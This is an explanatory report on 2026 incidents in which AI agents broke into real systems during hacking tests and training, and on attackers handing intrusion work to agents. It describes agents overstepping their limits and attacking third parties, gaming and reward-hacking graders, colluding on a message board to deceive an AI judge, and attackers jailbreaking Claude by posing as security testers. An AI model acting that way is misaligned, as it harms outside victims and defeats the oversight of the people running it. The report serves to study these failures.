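Irregular's open connection may have been intentional. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic. By that account, the companies had not fully agreed how such tests should run. Anthropic mentions both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". Either way, the agents had no sandbox to break out of, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

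Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. The News, carrying a Reuters report, quotes Meta as saying that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. The technology publication The Information had reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Meta's statement does not confirm this. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

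Google's cases took longer to become public. Willison, who keeps a running list of such incidents, quotes press reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during an Irregular test. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Google said the model ended each intrusion when it determined the company was real. Google had known since July but confirmed the cases only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google had not thought them worth disclosing because the model did no harm and stopped.

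### An escape without an attack

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cheated on a hacking test but did not break into anyone's system, though it is often listed with these cases. In early August the research firm Frontier Security announced that the model had left the test and reached the internet. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the agent then downloaded the test's answer key from GitHub and read the solution.

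Frontier Security and AISI disagree about whether Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox. Frontier Security tested the model with Inspect, a free tool from AISI, and called the open connection a leak in the sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that AISI called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users of Inspect have to configure its containment themselves. Frontier Security says it never meant to allow internet access. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can run it without its developer's supervision.

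### OpenAI's agents in training

OpenAI's agents also caused trouble outside hacking tests. Willison's list includes agents that used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages over several weeks during a web research task. After this came out, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had edited pages, sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool. Another investigation found that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package registry, in May.

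The most sensitive target was a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent opened "public and non-public files" there, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. OpenAI took months to tell the Australian government.

Anthropic had a less serious case. In October *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them. Anyone can fill in that form, so the agents misused a public service but did not break into it.

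### The test cases compared

The table leaves out the incidents in training, for which less detail is public.

| Test and model | Route to the internet | Target | Result | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Irregular: Claude Opus 4.7 | Connection left open by mistake | Company with the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and access to several hundred rows of data; the agent carried on | Anthropic's review, 24 July |
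| Anthropic with Irregular: Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Users of PyPI | Code ran on 15 systems; entry to a security company | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic's review, 24 July |
| Anthropic with Irregular: research model | Same | One company's web application | Break-in; the agent then stopped | Anthropic's review, 24 July |
| AISI: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Deliberate access | Open-source project, its maintainers and outside services | Maintainer refused the malicious code | A member of the public during the attack; AISI's security team, 28 July |
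| Irregular for OpenAI: model not named | Connection left open by mistake | Website with the same name as the fictional target | Break-in and control of the site | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Irregular for Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Same | Unnamed company | Break-in; reported changes to internal systems | Discovery date not public; Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Irregular for Google: Gemini | Not public | Three companies | Three break-ins; the agent stopped each time | Google knew by July and confirmed it on 18 September |
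| Frontier Security: Kimi K3 | Access the firm says it did not intend | Answer key on GitHub | Cheating, with no break-in | Frontier Security, early August |

There is no public evidence that the victim raised the alarm in any of the break-ins in the table. Hugging Face looks like the exception, though its hundreds of attackers were also much easier to notice.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

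AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's original three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about 0.002%, or one in 47,000. AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, mostly because the two organisations counted different things.

AISI counted runs, while Anthropic counted three incidents, which involved six runs in total. Counting runs for both gives Anthropic a rate of one in 23,501 and halves the gap between the two rates. AISI also included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access. Few or none of AISI's 10 runs would meet Anthropic's standard.

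The totals also cover different kinds of runs. All of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 are runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it, and the company doesn't say how many had a working connection. If only a few thousand did, the rate among those runs would be many times higher. Dividing Anthropic's later count of four by the 9.2 million transcripts in its wider search would give one in 2.3 million, which is even less meaningful because it would depend on how many transcripts the company chose to search.

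AISI's 8.2% also depends heavily on which models it tested. The 10 runs were nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. Even with this breakdown, the incidents are too few and too closely linked to show much about how often this happens. Agents in later AISI runs picked up accounts and instructions from earlier ones, and four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario with the same unlucky name.

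These numbers don't measure how often publicly available products attack outside systems, because the agents had instructions to hack and the testers had removed safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its agents did. AISI says the configurations it tested are not for sale and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

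That is somewhat reassuring about commercial products, but it doesn't mean they never attack outside systems. The agents that took over public wikis were doing web research, so an agent can misuse other people's systems without being told to hack. Which cases are known also depends on who looked and who chose to publish. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and Google waited about two months to disclose its own.

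### The official response

The companies and AISI have mostly responded by changing their tests. AISI is restricting internet access in its cyber ranges and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on scope, isolation and stop conditions with outside testers, and Irregular is writing a paper on safe testing. Anthropic and AISI said they planned to have METR, the evaluator that studied the Hugging Face attack, review their incidents.

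On 7 August the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask when the company first detected the break-in, what instructions the model had, and whether anyone was monitoring the test. It set a deadline of 7 September. The office also called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Its letter refers to the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access across several sandboxes. That description fits OpenAI's agents but not those in Irregular's tests, where the connection was already open. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Entrepreneur.

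Australia complained mainly about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October. He said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet.

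The European Union has gone furthest towards formal enforcement. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an October Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

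On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August.

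It is uncertain whether the Act applies. Lawyers doubted in October that it did, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption may also fit some cases better than others, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, but a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

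## Why did agents attack systems that nobody told them to attack?

The agents in these incidents were mostly trying to pass their tests. In the incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found no sign that it had any goal beyond the exercise. This goal explains why the agents kept working, but not why they broke into strangers' systems instead of giving up. They did that partly because some of the tasks had no solution, and partly because of how the companies had trained the models.

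### Tasks with no solution

An ExploitGym task is impossible if the flaw it names cannot give anyone control of the program. PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the message board, had a task like this. It concluded that the flaw was useless because the program throws away the output the flaw affects, and then asked other agents for ideas.

Many agents on the board were in the same position. No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's tasks in OpenAI's tests. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to METR, an agent that cannot exploit a program often looks for a different version of it or for instructions online, and both searches led to Artifactory, the package store, where the agent could find the board.

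The 93% probably overstates the effect of impossibility, because an agent that solved its task stopped working and had less time to find the board. "Unsolved" is also not quite the same as "impossible". As METR understands it, OpenAI did not check whether agents had used the flaw named in the task, so some of its "solved" tasks may be impossible to solve properly. That would explain why ExploitGym's designers count more impossible tasks than OpenAI has unsolved ones.

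An impossible task was not enough to make an agent join in. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over its tens of thousands of agents, more than 4,000 agents had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 used the main board.

### What training rewarded

AI companies train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes an agent gets a high score by taking a shortcut that the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking, and training then makes the agent more likely to take that shortcut again.

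After the intrusion, OpenAI searched records of millions of past training and test runs for this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden library, copied the library into its answer and earned a reward.

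In another task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social network show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain control of the machine, and changed the time. In both cases the agent earned a reward for using access that nobody had meant to give it, as an intruder does, so training made it more likely to do so again.

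Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In one of those runs, OpenAI also found that the agent more often probed the systems around it in forbidden ways. Most of the cheating was milder, such as finding answers on public websites. OpenAI points out that people often want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

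Training also encouraged the agents to cooperate. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems during training. Other agents found the notes and began cooperating, and training reinforced this too. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

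The internal model trained during the weeks when agents were using the first Artifactory message board, so starting another board in July may have been partly a learned habit. However, PHASEONE10841 treated the idea as new in its written reasoning.

The model was also trained to persist. During the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI gave agents different limits on how much they could reason, and those with higher limits were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board. They may have had more time to find the board, but OpenAI also reports that agents turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked on a task.

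All this evidence about training comes from OpenAI, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose. The evidence is also only correlational, since OpenAI does not report training a similar model without the faulty rewards to see whether it behaved better. Still, the shortcuts in training look so much like what the agents did in July that a connection is likely.

The same explanation fits Anthropic's models less well. In some training runs, Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. This did not become more common as training went on, and the company found no single cause, but adding training on good conduct reduced it. Cheating itself is widespread, though. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

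### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI's report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR and Redwood Research found that most of the agents had another main aim, to learn how the test was scored.

By the time of the attack, the agents no longer needed the answers. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and knew about its AI judge. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, because they expected the judge to notice and fail the attempt. They thought they had to fool the judge to use the flags, so they wanted to know how it worked.

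As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using this judge. The agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags on the first night. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the judge, and broke into another company partly to learn about the judge.

METR used AI agents to label the motives that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the labelling agents picked one main motive for each attacker, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

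On 9 July, at the start of the search, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset that contained another model's attempts at CyberGym tasks. Those records could have contained solutions, clues about scoring, or both, so OpenAI's account is incomplete rather than wrong.

Many agents had only a vague idea of what they might find. JAN183411, the first agent to run code on Hugging Face's servers, reasoned that records of earlier attempts "could have novel exploration". PHASEONE[big], the board's main organiser, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the practice targets. It ordered other agents to look for a connection, and they found none. The agents would still have had reasons to break in even if they couldn't have stolen any answers.

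Some agents also acted to help others. Of the 100, 21 mentioned helping their peers and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. Elsewhere on the board, one agent with a large allowance left decided to end its run early to gather information for the group, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." METR saw very little bargaining and did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

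### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

Many agents recognised that they weren't authorised to attack Hugging Face, according to their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. It based these findings on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't say exactly how often agents recognised the limits.

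The agents rarely changed what they did after recognising the limits. One accepted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way because of the ethical risks, but kept using other stolen credentials.

METR reports that one agent refused to take part. It noticed that another agent was probably uploading datasets to run code on Hugging Face and concluded that this was malicious.

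The agents were more reluctant to deceive a person than to break into a platform. One agent had found email credentials on the outside machine and asked the board whether it could write to the researcher who owned a private dataset to request access. Agent 38148c vetoed this as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. Yet 38148c had itself found the leaked Hugging Face credentials and the method for reading the company's files.

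No agent warned a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious way to report, but METR did not see any of them look for one.

### Did it matter whether the target was real?

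In several of its attacks, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the targets were simulated, so the attacks could have been honest mistakes. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. In August, AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios. Both organisations then ran experiments to find out.

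In September Anthropic withdrew its July judgement. It had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record of the model's attack through PyPI, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, each on its own. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that it was reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to complete its task.

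The other Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, but it went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The unreleased research model had stopped on its own in the real incident, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

AISI studied the attack in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran models through it, and asked the models directly about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm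 real people.

AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. So the belief that the target was fake does not explain the attacks well. Anthropic got Mythos 5 to stop by giving it unambiguous evidence, but in a different scenario, and the model may have treated a plain statement in AISI's replay as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though these problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

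Anthropic published its own study of the same incident on the same day in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test, focusing on the run with the attack on the open-source project. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model also showed severe overreach. These findings were worse than those in September, when Anthropic said that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in the earlier incidents.

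Replays have an unavoidable weakness. The target really is simulated, so a model that says so is correct, even if its reasons are bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating attacks in such tests as important evidence of a problem. The real incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 used the same kind of reasoning when real people were on the other end.

In Anthropic's replica of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often included claims that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to judge. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or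 awareness of the test explains the improvement.

If the newer models hold back because they suspect a test, their lower rate is a poor guide to how they would treat a real target. But suspecting a test does not always lead to restraint. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

### Was it only a configuration error?

Faulty test environments made the attacks possible. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. AISI, quoted by The Record, said that its own test design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but it had not expected the agent to go so far.

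Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents reached the internet in different ways. He argues that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring could have stopped the attacks sooner, but its absence doesn't explain why the agents started them.

Comparing models in the same environment is a better test of the claim. If the configuration alone were to blame, different models should behave similarly. But in AISI's original test, nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5, and most of the other models took none. Anthropic's replica showed a similar difference under more controlled conditions, with rates of 80% and 30%.

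Without the configuration error, the agents in Anthropic's cases would not have had the opportunity to attack, but the model's training and instructions affected whether they took it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that containment will become harder as models improve, so developers must assume that agents will get such opportunities. Anthropic similarly says its own models should behave well even when other protections fail.

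### What changes with production instructions

A model's instructions can greatly affect how often it attacks systems outside its task. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test that measures how often agents do this while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and harness from its commercial products. With the commercial setup, these attacks fell by a factor of more than 100.

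Early in its discussion, OpenAI's report gives the hundredfold drop for the ChatGPT setup and says the rate "can" fall that far. Later, it says the setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the rate to less than 1% of the original, and calls the experiments preliminary. These may be two separate results or two descriptions of the same one.

The result is evidence that the models' abilities did not make the attacks unavoidable. The Codex instructions encourage an agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The agents had worked hard to get around ExploitGym's rule that only the named flaw counted, so a general instruction about boundaries may work better than a rule about scoring. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

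A hundredfold reduction could still leave many attacks. OpenAI does not give the original rate in its discussion. If agents had attacked outside systems in half of the original runs, they would still do so in 50 of every 10,000 runs. At Hugging Face, a few agents made the main discoveries and hundreds of others followed. OpenAI doesn't say whether its new test included a message board where agents could encourage one another in this way.

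It also doesn't say which model it tested. It locked the internal model away after the intrusion, so the result may come from a different model that was already less prone to such attacks.

The tests where the trouble occurred also lacked the commercial setup. OpenAI now sets conditions on the affected models' instructions, network access and monitoring before it lets them run again.

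## How much of their hacking do criminals and states hand over to agents?

In the best-documented intrusions that people directed in 2025 and 2026, criminals and spies gave agents most of the technical work but kept a few decisions for themselves. In the test incidents, nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

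The group wrote software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a credential, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and that the attacks were defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to reach other systems on the network, and what data to take. Between those decisions, Claude chose which services to examine, wrote exploits, worked out which credentials opened which systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

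The approvals took little time. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore roughly 3 to 5%, well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to humans across the whole campaign. The higher figure may include preparation, but Anthropic does not show its calculation.

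Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented some public information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic knows from the requests that an agent was at work. At the busiest times Claude received thousands of them, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person to have approved each one. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files and not just answering questions.

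Critics mainly object that outsiders can check very little of the report. Anthropic named no victims and did not set out its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. It also published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other companies could have looked for in their own records. Such reports normally keep victims' names private but include indicators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers later cases, includes them for several groups.

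### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In February 2026 Gambit Security disclosed that an attacker had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government agencies. It published a full technical report on 10 April. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, the campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February. The targets included the federal tax authority, Mexico City's civil registry and a water utility in Monterrey.

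Accounts of Gambit's findings differ on how many operators and agencies were involved. Most describe a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Most count nine agencies, but ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, which is based on the earlier disclosure, counts at least ten, including a financial institution.

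The most widely repeated figure is 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so these records cannot each belong to a different resident. The tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

The AI did much of the work, but the operator seems to have steered it closely. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that AI generated about 75% of the activity that ran commands on the victims' machines. ThaiCERT reports more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, or about 20 a day over seven weeks. The attacker presented the work as a search for bugs, and got around Claude's objections to deleting logs by claiming to be doing authorised security research.

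Claude showed the most initiative at the water utility. The industrial security company Dragos, quoted in the web summary *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, found that Claude had recognised on its own that the utility's industrial control systems mattered, judged them a valuable target and looked for ways to reach them from the office network.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more modest role for AI. It says the attackers in this breach and in related activity in June 2026 used models to troubleshoot problems.

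Gambit found the breach because the attacker had left their Claude conversation logs accessible online. This evidence is easier to trust than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because it came from outside the AI companies. But the logs are better evidence of AI use than of what the attacker stole, because Claude had exaggerated its successes in the earlier campaign and could have done so here.

### An attacker that called itself an agent

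Software projects on GitHub often run automated workflows, for example to test a change proposed by a stranger. A badly set up workflow runs the stranger's code with the project's credentials. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw searched public projects for this mistake and attacked at least seven of them, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog.

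*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, reports that the account ran its own code in at least six of the projects, though the introduction says at least four. The worst damage was to Trivy, a popular tool that scans software for flaws. The attacker stole a credential and used it 19 minutes later to change the project directly. The attacker then used the same credential to hide the project from the public, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to a marketplace for code-editor extensions. The attacker also left the message "You're safe now" in the project, presenting the attack as a favour.

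The attacker adapted to each project. It tried six times over 18 hours to get into one, changing its approach until it succeeded. In another, it planted a prompt injection aimed at an AI code reviewer. The reviewer, which ran on Claude, detected the injection and refused to follow it.

The most direct evidence that hackerbot-claw was an agent is its profile, which described an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Other investigators mostly accept this description. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the campaign autonomous, and Datadog describes its attacker as an AI agent. The range of techniques and the repeated corrections are consistent with an agent, but a skilled person with an AI assistant could have produced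 them too.

A person may also have rehearsed the attack. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* identifies a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier, although some evidence suggests that its owner was only reusing public training material. Boost Security reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, an AI agent, and that the attacks took place over about 37 hours. In its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, Upwind suspects that the attacker was a security tester and reports that the individual steps needed no human operator.

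If that is right, the agent had more freedom than Claude did in GTG-1002. A person set the general aim, and the agent chose the victims by looking for projects with a mistake it could exploit.

### Attacks on cloud accounts and websites

In September 2026, Google's investigators described a more limited use of agents, in which the attacker broke in before building the agents and wrote instructions for what they should do next. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker, who probably wanted money, built a group of agents inside an organisation's cloud systems from a coding chatbot and those instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that they scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems without help.

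Attackers no longer have to build such systems themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns about intruders who use agent software designed for security testing. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes one of these tools, CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft later linked the same tool to a break-in at an internet provider, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The attacker reached subscriber records and planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes. The speed alone is weak evidence that agents did the work, because an ordinary script can repeat one attack on similar servers just as quickly.

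In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent that was looking for credentials to Amazon's cloud service. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

In April Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In November of the same year, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish.

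The attackers in that case used a system that Google calls exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watches for security fixes to widely used software. It works out which flaw a fix repairs, writes an exploit and runs it against sites that may not have installed the fix yet. Google found victims' data on the attackers' server that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google linked the operation to Russian speakers through comments in the code, but did not name a group or a government.

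People still built the system and supplied the access keys for its language models. Google's claim means that nobody had to step in during an intrusion. Whether this was the first such attack depends on the definition, since Upwind had called hackerbot-claw "fully autonomous" earlier in the year. The system in Google's case also worked out new exploits, whereas hackerbot-claw looked for known kinds of mistakes.

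### What people kept for themselves

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five operations that ran between December 2025 and August 2026 and shows how differently attackers divided the work.

| Group | Targets | Work left to agents | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it; running phishing campaigns | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions |
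| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies and their customers, among others | In one case, nearly all the work of stealing login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | About 50 organisations | Searching security products for unknown flaws and writing exploits; collecting public documents | Developed the system, used its results and took part in intrusions |
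| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days, among others | Testing web applications and exploiting flaws | Defined the limits of each attack |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political and related organisations, at least 14 of them breached | Reconnaissance, reviewing code and checking findings | Chose the political cause and published the stolen data |

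People generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. They had little reason to hand these decisions to agents. An operator who spends ten minutes approving four hours of an agent's work would save only those ten minutes by removing the approval, and a mistake could expose the operation or waste it on the wrong victim.

The agents' unreliability may also have become less of a problem. GTG-50020's workflow retested each finding to check that the access worked before adding it to a report. This addresses one of the weaknesses that had slowed GTG-1002, at least for claims that a machine can check.

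Attacks that gave agents more autonomy were not necessarily more harmful. Anthropic writes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. Agents mainly made attacks cheaper and let one person, such as the hacktivist, handle many victims at once.

### How can investigators prove that an agent was the attacker?

A victim's logs show which commands ran, but not whether they came from a person, a script or a model. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that campaigns run by agents leave distinct traces even though they use standard tools. Such traces can make an agent the most likely explanation, but they rarely show how much a person directed it.

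The best evidence of how much attackers hand over to agents comes from the attackers' side. An AI company can see the instructions its model received and the actions that followed, as Anthropic could with GTG-1002. Investigators can also find the attackers' own files, as Gambit and Google did. Without either source, investigators have to rely on indirect signs or the attacker's word, and an attacker may have reasons to exaggerate. An account that asks for donations, for example, attracts more attention by presenting itself as a self-directed AI researcher than as a person with a script.

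Even an AI company's records can be misleading, because attackers can use stolen access keys. The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate users. ShinyHunters affiliates similarly used keys they found during break-ins.

### How common are highly autonomous attacks?

The broadest count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25.

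The more autonomous cases are recent. The two upper categories together accounted for none of the 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 (45%) of the 177 so far in 2026. That percentage is a share of reported attacks that involved AI, not of all attacks. The database also includes frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which are not intrusions, so the share among intrusions is probably higher. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

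Anthropic's records of banned accounts suggest that attackers give agents less autonomy. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, but few had used AI for lateral movement. Most of these attackers therefore had an agent but used it mainly to prepare attacks. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

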